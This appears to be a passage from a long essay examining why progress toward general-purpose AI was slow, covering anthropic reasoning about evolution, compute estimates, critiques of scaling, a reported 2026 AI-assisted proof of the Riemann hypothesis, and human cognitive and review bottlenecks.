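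Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Those rooms hold everyone if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people if it landed tails. Under SSA, heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. Under SIA, you should have started out thinking tails was 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Your room number cancels this out, so the odds are even.

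Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the fact that we evolved is no evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, since all civilisations make the same observation. The self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly favours easy evolution, which produces 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations. Even if all the other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times as likely as easy evolution, someone who accepted SIA should still be almost certain that evolution was easy. Two observations limit how easy it could have been. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and we see no aliens, though we might expect to if intelligence evolved quickly everywhere.

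This would rescue the second premise, but SIA also implies that anyone who assigns any probability above zero to a world with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that we live in one. A rule that produces so much certainty from so little evidence is a poor basis for forecasting a technology. SSA is more useful here because it leaves the question open to evidence from biology.

### Convergent evolution and hard steps

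Some of that evidence comes from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently. Our existence guarantees that every step towards human intelligence happened once, but not that any happened twice. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and some use of tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to pull up a bucket of food. Getting from a worm's nervous system to this kind of intelligence probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

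This evidence doesn't settle how hard the earliest and latest steps toward human intelligence were. The wormlike ancestor already had nerve cells, which evolved only once and might have been a fluke. It may also have had some less obvious lucky feature that its descendants all inherited. For example, eyes have evolved in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. No second species has reached human-level intelligence, either. That might be because the last step is hard, or because the first species to take it hinders the others, as humans may have done by driving all the other hominids to extinction. Octopus and crow brains might also work in a way that can't be extended to human intelligence, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess but do nothing else.

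The timing of evolution provides a second kind of evidence. A step is "hard" if its expected duration is longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. Robin Hanson compares such steps to locks that a burglar opens by trial and error. Some locks would take an hour on average, others ten or 100 hours, but you hear only about burglars who opened them all in a total of one hour or less. Those burglars typically spent about the same fraction of an hour on each hard lock, and had about that much time left at the end.

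The number of hard steps therefore affects how early we should expect to find ourselves. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to tⁿ. Among planets where intelligence evolves at some point in a habitable period T, the share where it has done so by time t is:

(t/T)ⁿ

Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left, so humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through its habitable period. With one hard step, 80% of civilisations would appear at least this early. With seven the figure is 21%, with 20 it is about 1%, and with 100 it is two in ten billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps. These steps also tend to be spread out over the habitable period, which makes it unlikely that more than one happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

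This method can count hard steps, but it can't measure how hard each one was. A step that takes ten billion years on average and one that takes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years would leave the same record on the rare planets where they happened. For AI, it matters more where the hard steps came. Engineers already have computers, so they don't have to repeat the origin of life or of many-celled animals. A hard step in the design of nerve cells, or between apes and humans, would be more worrying.

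The physicist Brandon Carter used the same timing to argue that intelligence is rare. There is no reason why the time intelligence typically takes to evolve should be close to the time a planet stays habitable, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared earlier in Earth's history, so it is probably much longer, which would mean that few planets ever produce a civilisation. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this is evidence against the view that intelligence evolves very easily.

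Overall, they conclude that SSA gives the second premise moderate support, mainly because the evidence rules out many of the ways evolving a brain could have been extremely hard. This makes human-level AI look feasible, but it is only weak evidence about the pace of progress, since engineers can take a century to solve a problem that is well within their reach.

### Rerunning evolution on a computer

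Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computing power the second version of the argument would need. The world has about 10¹⁹ insects. If each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, that makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they rounded up to 10²⁵ to include other animals. A simple model of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would have to run the simulation a billion times faster than real life:

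10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

The estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, sustained for a year, depending on how detailed the model of a neuron is. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, supercomputers would take 100 years to reach the bottom of the range and nearly 190 to reach the top.

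Engineers could probably reproduce the evolution of intelligence with much less computation. Natural selection doesn't specifically favor intelligence, whose benefits to an animal often don't make up for the extra energy and slower growth it requires. A lot of selection goes into unrelated contests, such as the one between immune systems and parasites, and the same fatal mutations keep recurring. Avoiding this waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and Shulman and Bostrom found no good way to choose between these figures. But the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their surroundings. If the evolution of intelligence did take extraordinary luck, engineers would also have to simulate a huge number of planets. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that this version of the argument could succeed.

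Engineers have since made a lot of progress without rerunning evolution. Even the bottom of the range adds up to about 3 × 10³⁸ operations over the year, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 with roughly 10²³, about 10¹⁵ times fewer. One reason is that at each step of training, the computer works out how a small change to each of the network's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would affect its errors, then changes them all in the direction that reduces those errors, rather than blindly. Another is that the network learns from text people wrote, which is a product of intelligence that had already evolved.

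The success of trained models is better evidence for the third premise than anything available in 2012. Like the evolution of sonar, it also avoids the selection effect, because people would be here whether or not neural networks had learned to program. If workable methods of thinking were extremely rare, it would be surprising that such a simple training procedure found ones that can translate, write software and prove theorems. Because the models rely on human text, engineers haven't shown that they could have produced intelligence from nothing, but they don't need to.

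Octopus brains still raise the worry that an impressive design may not develop any further. Shulman and Bostrom describe a kind of dead end that the timing evidence can't detect, in which an early type of nervous system spreads everywhere, can't develop into anything much better and leaves no room for a rival. They suggest that engineers could get stuck in a similar way, although people find it easier than evolution does to abandon a design and start again.

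### The argument that an idea is missing

Critics of large language models think that something like this has happened. Companies train a large neural network to predict text, then train it further, increasingly with reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever led to success. They then freeze the parameters and release the model. The critics can accept that models built this way will keep getting better at many things, but they claim that no amount of extra computing power will make such a model general, because the method leaves something out.

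A learning method has to assume something about which patterns to look for, or it would have too many possibilities to search. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that such assumptions make learning efficient but can also limit how good the system ever gets. Once a system reaches that limit, more computing power won't help, and somebody has to change the method.

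Critics most often name three abilities that AI lacks. The first is continual learning, which means getting better at a job by doing it, as a new employee does over the first few months. The second is sample efficiency, or learning from few examples. The third is forming new concepts instead of recombining those that people have already put into words.

Thane Ruthenis made one of the most detailed versions of the case in *A Bear Case* in March 2025. Ruthenis noticed that a model could be very good at one task and bad at another so similar that any person who could do the first could do both. This is odd if the model has a general skill, but makes sense if it has learned a huge number of solutions from its training data and can adapt each of them slightly. On this view, a larger model has learned more solutions, so people take longer to notice its limits, but it still fails when a task is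 too far from anything in its training data. Reinforcement learning would help only where answers are easy to check. Ruthenis also thought that if models could work independently at all, the crude attempts in early 2023 to let them run on their own would have shown it.

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis writes that "not many" insights remain and guesses that they will take 5 to 15 years.

Most AI researchers seem to have agreed at the time that scaling was not enough. That month, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025), with a survey of 475 people. Of these, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. According to van der Weij, 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. The news site The Decoder reported that 60%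 expected human-like thinking to require methods that are at least half symbolic. Symbolic methods use explicit rules and logic instead of learned patterns.

The survey's 76% is weaker evidence for a long delay than it seems. Someone who thinks current methods need one small addition would give the same answer as someone who thinks the field must start again, and researchers' forecasts from this period have mostly turned out too slow. Genewein and colleagues, who work at one of the companies trying to build human-level AI, also report a fairly broad consensus that the standard recipe is insufficient for it. People disagree about how much is missing. Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current method, such as better memory, from paradigm shifts, such as a new kind of network. They expect some evolutions to be necessary and think these might be enough. Many known weaknesses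 have already shrunk as companies added new stages of training, longer reasoning and tool use.

These additions make the argument hard to test. If a model overcomes a weakness, supporters of the current method can say it worked, and critics can say the company added the missing idea. It is fairer to judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how its makers built it. The table lists, for each claim, a result that would refute it.

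| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Models can solve only problems close to ones in their training data | A solution to a problem that nobody had solved, preferably one that people named in advance |
| Models lose their way in long, unfamiliar work | A project of many months in a new setting, finished without an expert's guidance |
| Models can't learn continually | A model that improves at a particular job over several months, with no loss of its other skills |
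| Models need too many examples | A model that learns a skill absent from its training data from about as many examples as a person needs |
| Models can't form new concepts | A model trained only on texts from before a certain date that arrives at an important concept from after it |

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The first of these results has now happened. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

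The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the logic. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports another full check, of all 175,187 files, which found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a more general form of the hypothesis.

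The Riemann hypothesis was the result that people had most often picked beforehand as a warning sign, according to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argues that sceptics can therefore no longer reply that there are many famous problems and AI has solved one that happened to suit it. A week before the proof, forecasters had expected it in 2035.

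The claim that models can solve only problems close to ones they have seen is therefore false, at least in mathematics. No solution to the Riemann hypothesis was available for them to learn from. Ruthenis expected that longer reasoning would not solve mathematics, and wrote that if it did, this "might invalidate the rest of my predictions". Mathematics still has open problems, but it is much closer to being solved than Ruthenis expected. However, *A Bear Case* was too optimistic about the FrontierMath benchmark. Ruthenis mostly expected AI to beat it by the end of 2025, which was some months too early.

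The evidence on long, unfamiliar work is more mixed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a comparison in Quanta Magazine between Alpöge's proof, which took months of expert guidance, and more than 370 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. So models can do original mathematics on their own, but the hardest result so far came from a model working with an expert. Alpöge chose the general approach, and Claude then went far ahead in parts of the subject Alpöge didn't know well. We can't tell from one case how much longer Claude would have taken alone, or whether it would have succeeded.

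The 17 million lines also don't show that a model can sustain a coherent argument of that length. More than 99% of them were unnecessary, since a version of about 76,000 lines existed five days after the announcement and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. The draft was new and written in ordinary mathematical prose, with no program to check it. Ruthenis had argued that models can't tell good ideas from bad ones without a person's help. Finding an error in a proof is easier than judging whether a research idea is promising, but it is at least a step towards that.

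All of this happened in mathematics, where a computer can check whether a model has succeeded. Progress has been weaker on tasks that are hard to check, and Ruthenis's claim about those tasks could still be true.

### New concepts

It is harder to say whether Claude formed a new concept. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres also cites, said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds like recombination on an enormous scale. But Claude itself suggested one of the central steps. The proof developed from a method that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the problem. That method depends on counting how many times a function vanishes at a point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge and Claude substituted a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed how long the chain should be.

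Mathematicians may eventually see this as a new idea or as a clever use of old ones, but they must first understand the proof. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide reduced the main step to 13 statements but proved none of them outright.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a possible limit they call the abstraction barrier. Alexander Lerchner, one of the group, proposed that a system trained mainly on human writing may be confined to the concepts in that writing. People developed ideas such as force from their experience of the physical world, while a model receives them ready-made. Suppose someone trained a modern model on the same amount of text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity.

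They are probably right, but no one before Newton could have done it either. It took many people more than 200 years, with new instruments and a great many experiments. A fairer comparison would give a large group of models the same knowledge, a laboratory and plenty of time, and nobody knows what the result would be. An easier test would use a later cut-off and a smaller discovery, as in the last row of the table.

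If the barrier exists, a model might have to learn from raw observations and test its ideas on the real world, which would limit progress to the speed of experiments. But the barrier would matter most for AI that goes beyond human knowledge. Genewein and colleagues suggest that it might stop a single system at about human level, but that large groups of such systems could still achieve more. The barrier is therefore a poor explanation of why AI took so long to get this far. Most jobs don't require anyone to invent a concept as new as force once was, and if recombining known ideas is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it is probably enough for a lot of other work.

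### Learning from few examples and on the job

AI models are much less sample-efficient than people. Someone who read eight hours a day for 70 years would get through about 3 billion words, while companies train models on trillions. The mathematical results don't change this, because the training data contain a great deal of mathematics.

The comparison with children is somewhat unfair. A child starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a network starts from random numbers, so its training has to supply some of what the child inherits. Once trained, a model can often pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its instructions. Needing a lot of data matters little in subjects where data is plentiful, but it is a more serious weakness in a field with only a few dozen examples, or in a company where nobody has written down how the work is done.

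The lack of continual learning may be the most important remaining gap. A model with frozen parameters starts each new task with the same knowledge it had at release. It can use whatever fits into its context window, the text it can take in at one time, but it doesn't otherwise retain what it works out. Continuing to train it on new material overwrites old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

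How much a model is held back by not learning continually depends on how much people learn on the job. In software they seem to learn a great deal, since METR's outside contractors were much slower than the people who maintained its code. A model that can't learn continually is in some ways like a contractor who is always new. It may be faster and better informed than the staff, but it starts each day without what it learned on the job before.

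A model can make up for the lack of continual learning by keeping notes, searching its earlier work and writing tools for later use. Genewein and colleagues point out that human culture works similarly, since people build on books and tools that others have left them, and that some researchers count this as continual learning in a broad sense. Companies can also train the next model on what the last one produced. If they do this every few months, the lack of continual learning repeatedly delays the transfer of general knowledge, but it remains a larger problem for private knowledge that never reaches the training data.

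The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't show whether such substitutes are good enough. An expert who works with a model for months can remember what has failed and steer it away from trying the same thing again, so the two can make progress even if the model retains nothing. Genewein and colleagues, who cover results up to November 2026, still describe continual learning beyond the context window as a large open problem. They also say that many researchers are trying to solve it within the current approach, and they think the solution might be an addition to that approach rather than a reason to replace it.

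## Human cognitive limits as an explanation

A problem can take decades because it is hard, or because the people working on it are poorly equipped to solve it. Human minds are slow and can hold only a few things at once, so people might take a long time to find even a method that looks simple afterwards. As an explanation of slow AI progress, this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human minds have fixed limits on how much they can hold at once and how fast they can think.
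2. Building general-purpose AI takes more than fits within those limits.
3. Writing, teamwork and machines don't let people fully work around the limits.
4. So people make slow progress towards general-purpose AI.

Psychologists have good evidence for the first premise, and the history of invention gives the third some support, but the second is much harder to establish.

### How much a mind can hold

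Working memory holds whatever you are thinking about, such as a phone number between hearing it and dialling it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller made the number seven famous as its limit. Nelson Cowan's review, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), treats Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and puts the real limit at three to five chunks. Cowan notes in a later commentary that psychologists did rather little research on the number itself for about 40 years after Miller's article.

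A chunk is a group of items that memory handles as one unit. The letters U, S and A are one chunk to most adults and three to a child learning the alphabet. The limit is hard to measure because people silently repeat what they hear and combine it into larger chunks. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan prevented silent repetition and had people recall lists of single words or of word pairs they had already learned well. People recalled about three chunks however long the list was, and a familiar pair took up no more room than a single word.

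Practice can therefore fit more information into the same few chunks. People can usually repeat about nine binary digits. Sidney Smith, a psychologist in the 1950s, drilled himself to rename each group of four, so that 1010 became "10", and could then repeat about 40 digits by remembering only about ten names. In the same way, an experienced programmer may see one sorting routine where a beginner sees 20 separate lines.

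So experts can still have complex ideas despite a limit of four chunks. The limit is probably most restrictive at the frontier of research, where the material is too new for anyone to have learned it as chunks.

### How fast a mind can work

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They work out how many different actions a person could have taken in a task, convert that number into bits and divide by the time. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

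Slow fingers are not the cause. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a champion who memorises one in 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits at about 12 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's estimates for other activities include the following:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
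| Playing *Tetris* at a high level | about 7 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

A tenfold range is wide for a supposed constant, but tiny compared with the gap between behaviour and the senses. The colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Even exceptional people don't seem to exceed the limit. A 1970 report described someone who could apparently memorise images at 100 bits per second, but no supporting study has appeared since.

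People also seem to follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though examining many at once would be a great advantage. Zheng and Meister suggest that this limit exists because brains first evolved to steer animals towards food, and an animal can only go one way at a time.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure of 10 bits per second is the rate at which a person removes uncertainty about the result of a task. It is not a measure of intelligence. For a typist, the rate depends on which keys are pressed, not how hard. A mathematician who thinks for an hour about which of two approaches will work, and then picks one, has produced one bit. That is 36,000 times slower than a typist working at 10 bits per second, though the one bit may be worth more than everything the typist copied that day. We therefore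 can't use such a rate to work out how long people should need to invent general-purpose AI.

The rate is more useful as a limit on how much a person can learn. According to Zheng and Meister, someone who absorbed 10 bits per second, day and night, for 100 years would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

### The burden of knowledge

Slow learning becomes a bigger problem as knowledge accumulates. People can't inherit knowledge, so every new researcher starts with almost none and must learn more than the last generation did to reach the frontier. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. Researchers can respond by studying for longer or by specializing more narrowly, and specialists need to work in teams.

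Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, looked for these responses in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technical categories. Jones also found birth dates for about 55,000 inventors. Among those who first patented something between the ages of 25 and 35, the age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Jones measured specialisation by how often people who invented alone changed fields between one patent and the next, and found that they did so less often over time.

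Teams might have grown for other reasons, such as more expensive equipment or a new custom of sharing credit, and the inventors with known birth dates were not a random sample. A comparison between fields makes the burden-of-knowledge explanation more convincing. Jones measured how much earlier work a patent built on by tracing its citations, then the citations of the patents it cited, and so on. Fields with more earlier work had larger teams and more specialised inventors, but their inventors were about the same age at their first patent as those in other fields. Jones's explanation is that few people will train much longer than others for the same income, so people in these fields learn a narrower subject instead.

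For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and he may have been the only person in the world who did.

The extra training can't account for much of the delay in AI. At 0.66 years per decade, training lengthens by 3.3 years over half a century, which is less than a tenth of a 40-year career. Narrow expertise may cause more delay, because a person who knows only half of what an idea requires may never have it. Patents can't show how often this happens.

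The explanation also doesn't fit the timing of AI progress, which sped up as knowledge accumulated, when the burden should have been growing. One possible reason is that neural networks made a lot of older knowledge unnecessary. A student who joined the field in 2015 could do useful work without learning how to build an expert system or write a grammar by hand.

AI may eventually relieve the burden in other fields. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, suggests that AI could overcome the creative limits of individual people by combining wide-ranging knowledge. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, may be an early example.

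### Faster thought and more thinkers

A team can overcome the limits of one mind only if extra people can do what a better mind would. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that extra people often can't, because many discoveries depend on earlier ones. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, however many engineers were available.

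Yudkowsky calls the number of steps that must happen in sequence "serial causal depth", and human thought has little of it. Neurons fire around 100 times a second, so a second of thought allows only about 100 sequential steps, even if billions of neurons work in parallel. If people had talked without a break for the last 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the longest possible conversation would contain about a trillion remarks. A processor from 2013 could perform 100 times as many sequential operations in a day, though each operation is far simpler than a remark.

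Suppose that a field with 1,000 researchers needs to make ten discoveries, each of which depends on the one before. Every discovery takes 18 months of thinking and then six months of waiting for an experiment, so the field needs 20 years. We could help it in two ways:

- **Faster thought.** The same 1,000 people think ten times as fast. Each discovery now takes 1.8 months of thinking and six months of waiting, and the field finishes in 6.5 years.
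- **More thinkers.** The field grows to 10,000 people who think at the usual speed. If they could divide the thinking perfectly, they would also finish in 6.5 years. But some of them will repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results.

Economists often describe this loss with an exponent, λ. Multiplying the number of researchers by n multiplies the speed of their work by n^λ. If λ is 0.7, ten times as many people do the thinking five times as fast, and the field finishes in eight years. If λ is 0.3, they do it only twice as fast, and the field takes 12.5 years. The field needs at least five years either way, because ten six-month experiments must be run one after another.

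More thinkers would be better in some fields. Ten thousand people can do more laboratory work and probably have a wider range of ideas. If the ten discoveries didn't depend on each other, separate groups could also work on them all at once.

Neither change would let anyone hold more in mind at once. If a discovery required a person to consider eight unfamiliar things together, and nobody could combine them into fewer chunks, researchers working ten times as fast would still fail to make it.

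Real evidence on how well human minds combine is hard to interpret. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played an online game against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best members could have done alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky took Kasparov's win as a sign that human minds combine poorly, but later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, and accepted that this substantially weakened the evidence.

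Yudkowsky also proposes a test for whether thinking is the slow part of research. If a laboratory closes overnight so that its staff can sleep, the limit is its people rather than its instruments. Physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on a particle accelerator, so they would gain little from thinking faster. AI research is somewhere in between. Chips can train models all night, but if a run ends at 2 a.m., the next one may not start until someone decides in the morning what to try.

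Yudkowsky's broadest claim is that science gains little from extra scientists. There were vastly more of them after 1970, but the world doesn't seem to have changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. This is Yudkowsky's impression of many fields that he admits he knows only distantly. Harder problems could also explain why more scientists didn't bring faster change, but Yudkowsky mostly blames the way people organise and fund science. If that is right, better institutions could speed up research with the same human minds, and cognitive limits would explain less of the slowness.

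### The slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), the AI researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland apply a similar comparison to AI companies. They imagine three companies with the same total amount of computing but different researchers. The H100 in the table is a type of AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
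| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Typical of a leading AI company | Mixed, including some of the best | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research. It has 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times as fast as a person, so the 50 years in the table take one calendar year.

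Greenblatt starts with SlowCorp, whose staff have a huge number of chips but only a week to use them, so they can't learn much from one experiment before choosing the next. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp, which has a year, would match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of that time, or about five weeks. If having fewer, slower researchers reduces progress that much, having more, faster ones should increase it by a similar factor. AutomatedCorp should therefore make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20 times.

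The comparison accounts for the inefficiency of large teams. NormalCorp has five times as many staff as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp. With λ at 0.7 for the first increase and 0.3 for the second, each increase makes work about three times as fast.

These are guesses, and the two steps may not be as similar as they look. A farmer with 100 times less water will grow much less wheat, but 100 times more water won't help much without more land. AI companies have presumably chosen a sensible balance between staff and chips, so a large change in either direction could leave them short of one or the other. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and has remained useful throughout, so it would be surprising if today's balance were the point beyond which better researchers stopped helping.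 They also imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than people, to whom human researchers would look like AutomatedCorp. The aliens could use the same argument to conclude that human speed would bring little benefit.

A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objects that the scarce input might be experiments on models close to the largest size. Total computing power has grown enormously, but models have grown too, so the number of such experiments has not grown in the same way. The commenter doubts that anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting only on models as small as GPT-2. Greenblatt suggests that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. He estimates that this would mean using perhaps a thousandth of the training compute and giving up a little over four years of algorithmic progress.

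If the factor of 20 is right, AI research is slow compared with what much faster minds could do, which is probably true of most human work. But that doesn't explain why AI arrived later than people expected, because Simon and Minsky were predicting what human researchers would achieve, and they knew roughly how fast people think.

### Objections and replies

Human brains are much the same as they were in 1960, so their limits can't by themselves explain why AI progress sped up. Yudkowsky points out that agriculture, science and computers all brought growth without making anyone's brain larger or faster, so progress can happen at very different rates under the same limits.

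A defender of the explanation can reply that a fixed limit matters more at some times than at others. Cognitive limits might have held AI researchers back until computers became powerful enough to do part of the work for them. This is plausible, but it attributes the faster progress to better computers and uses cognitive limits only to explain why people needed those computers.

Another objection is that people rarely have to keep a whole problem in their heads. They write things down, divide the work and build tools. No engineer can think about every part of a modern processor at once, but each can design one part knowing only how it connects to the others.

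These methods have limits too. Yudkowsky imagines a person who can't understand linear algebra but is immortal and never gets bored. With enough paper, this person could simulate the mind of the mathematician John von Neumann by hand and still not understand linear algebra. Similarly, engineers can divide a problem among themselves only after someone has worked out how to divide it, and a single person may have to understand that whole idea.

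Machines extend human thinking further than paper does, because they let people use results that nobody fully understands. Computers checked the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. At five seconds a line, a person would need almost 12 years of full-time work to read it.

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, gives a reason to doubt the second premise. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and found that researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped at first but then stopped helping, and simpler methods that used far more computing power for search or learning eventually overtook those programs. In chess, programs that searched huge numbers of positions beat those that tried to imitate human understanding of the game. Something similar happened in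 Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton concludes that the contents of a mind are hopelessly complex, so researchers should build methods that can discover them instead of trying to build them in. If he is right, nobody has to understand everything inside a general-purpose AI to build one. They only have to understand the learning method, and a basic program for training a language model takes a few hundred lines of code. Training set the values of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, so nobody had to choose any of them by hand.

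Cognitive limits did slow the development of expert systems, because people, who think slowly, had to process all the knowledge that went into them. When researchers switched to systems that learn from data, people no longer had to process most of that knowledge first.

Proponents reply that people still need insight to find methods that work at a large scale. Researchers had to invent network designs and training procedures that make good use of so much computing power, and they had to choose which experiments to run. A huge search is also useless without a way to tell good results from bad ones. But this demands much less of human minds than designing intelligence piece by piece.

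Human minds have also succeeded in other hard sciences. Physicists discovered the neutron in 1932, and ten years later Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Fermi had calculated beforehand how many layers of uranium bricks the pile would need. Everyday experience doesn't prepare people to think about neutrons, yet these physicists did so with the same working memory that AI researchers have.

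Someone who accepts the explanation might reply that physics is unusually easy for limited minds to understand because a few equations describe a great many events, while intelligence may have no such short description. There is also a selection effect, because we tend to list the sciences that succeeded and forget the questions nobody has answered. Both points are reasonable, but the first attributes slow progress to something special about intelligence. That is largely the explanation from the difficulty of the problem, since the same minds did well elsewhere. The explanation from cognitive limits still needs independent evidence that AI demands more than people can hold in mind. Slow progress can't be that evidence, because it is what the explanation is meant to account for.

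### Human review of AI agents' work

A more recent version of the claim is about people who work with AI. In December 2025, Alexander Embiricos, who leads work on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, said on Lenny's Podcast that the "current underappreciated limiting factor" on the way to human-level AI was how fast people can type and juggle many prompts. *Human Typing Speed, Not AI Power, Is Slowing the Path to AGI*, in The Hans India, reports that Embiricos also included the time people spend checking the results. An agent could watch everything a programmer does and offer help, but somebody would still have to review all the code it wrote.

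In this version, a fixed human limit can explain a changing pace. The speed of human reviewers hardly mattered when AI wrote little code, but reviewing becomes the slow step once everything else is faster, as Amdahl's law predicts. Suppose a programmer spends eight hours writing a piece of software and two hours checking it. If an agent writes it in almost no time, the programmer can finish five times as many pieces. Running 100 agents at once won't increase this number, because each piece still needs two hours of the programmer's attention. If unfamiliar code takes four hours to check, the gain falls to two and a half times.

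Typing is probably a small part of the problem. Zheng and Meister estimate that people take in spoken English only about 30% faster than a good typist can write it. They also predict that a direct brain-computer link would carry only about 10 bits per second, which would make it no faster than talking on a telephone. Deciding what to ask for and judging whether the result is right take longer than typing.

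Embiricos's solution is to have agents check their own work. This can help a lot in mathematics, where most of OpenAI's October results needed only a single prompt and Lean can check a formal proof without anyone reading it. Automatic tests can do some of the same for software, but they only cover what somebody thought to test. An agent that misunderstood a request may write tests that repeat the misunderstanding.

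People may still have to review all AI work that calls for judgement. When METR's staff found AI-designed evaluations useless, the bottleneck was the quality of the AI's work, since faster reviewers would not have improved the evaluations. Limited human review and poor AI work are related problems, because people can check a reliable agent's work less often, as they would a trusted colleague's.

Embiricos expected early adopters to see steep productivity gains from 2026 and larger companies to follow over the next few years. He expected those gains to then feed back into AI research and bring human-level AI. Embiricos has a commercial interest in this forecast because OpenAI sells the agents. Gains in writing software also need not carry over to all of AI research. METR's studies suggest that software engineers' productivity with AI has improved much less than the length of task that AI can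 complete. We would expect such a gap if human attention were the bottleneck, but unreliable AI work could also produce it.

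## Research tools before AI assistants

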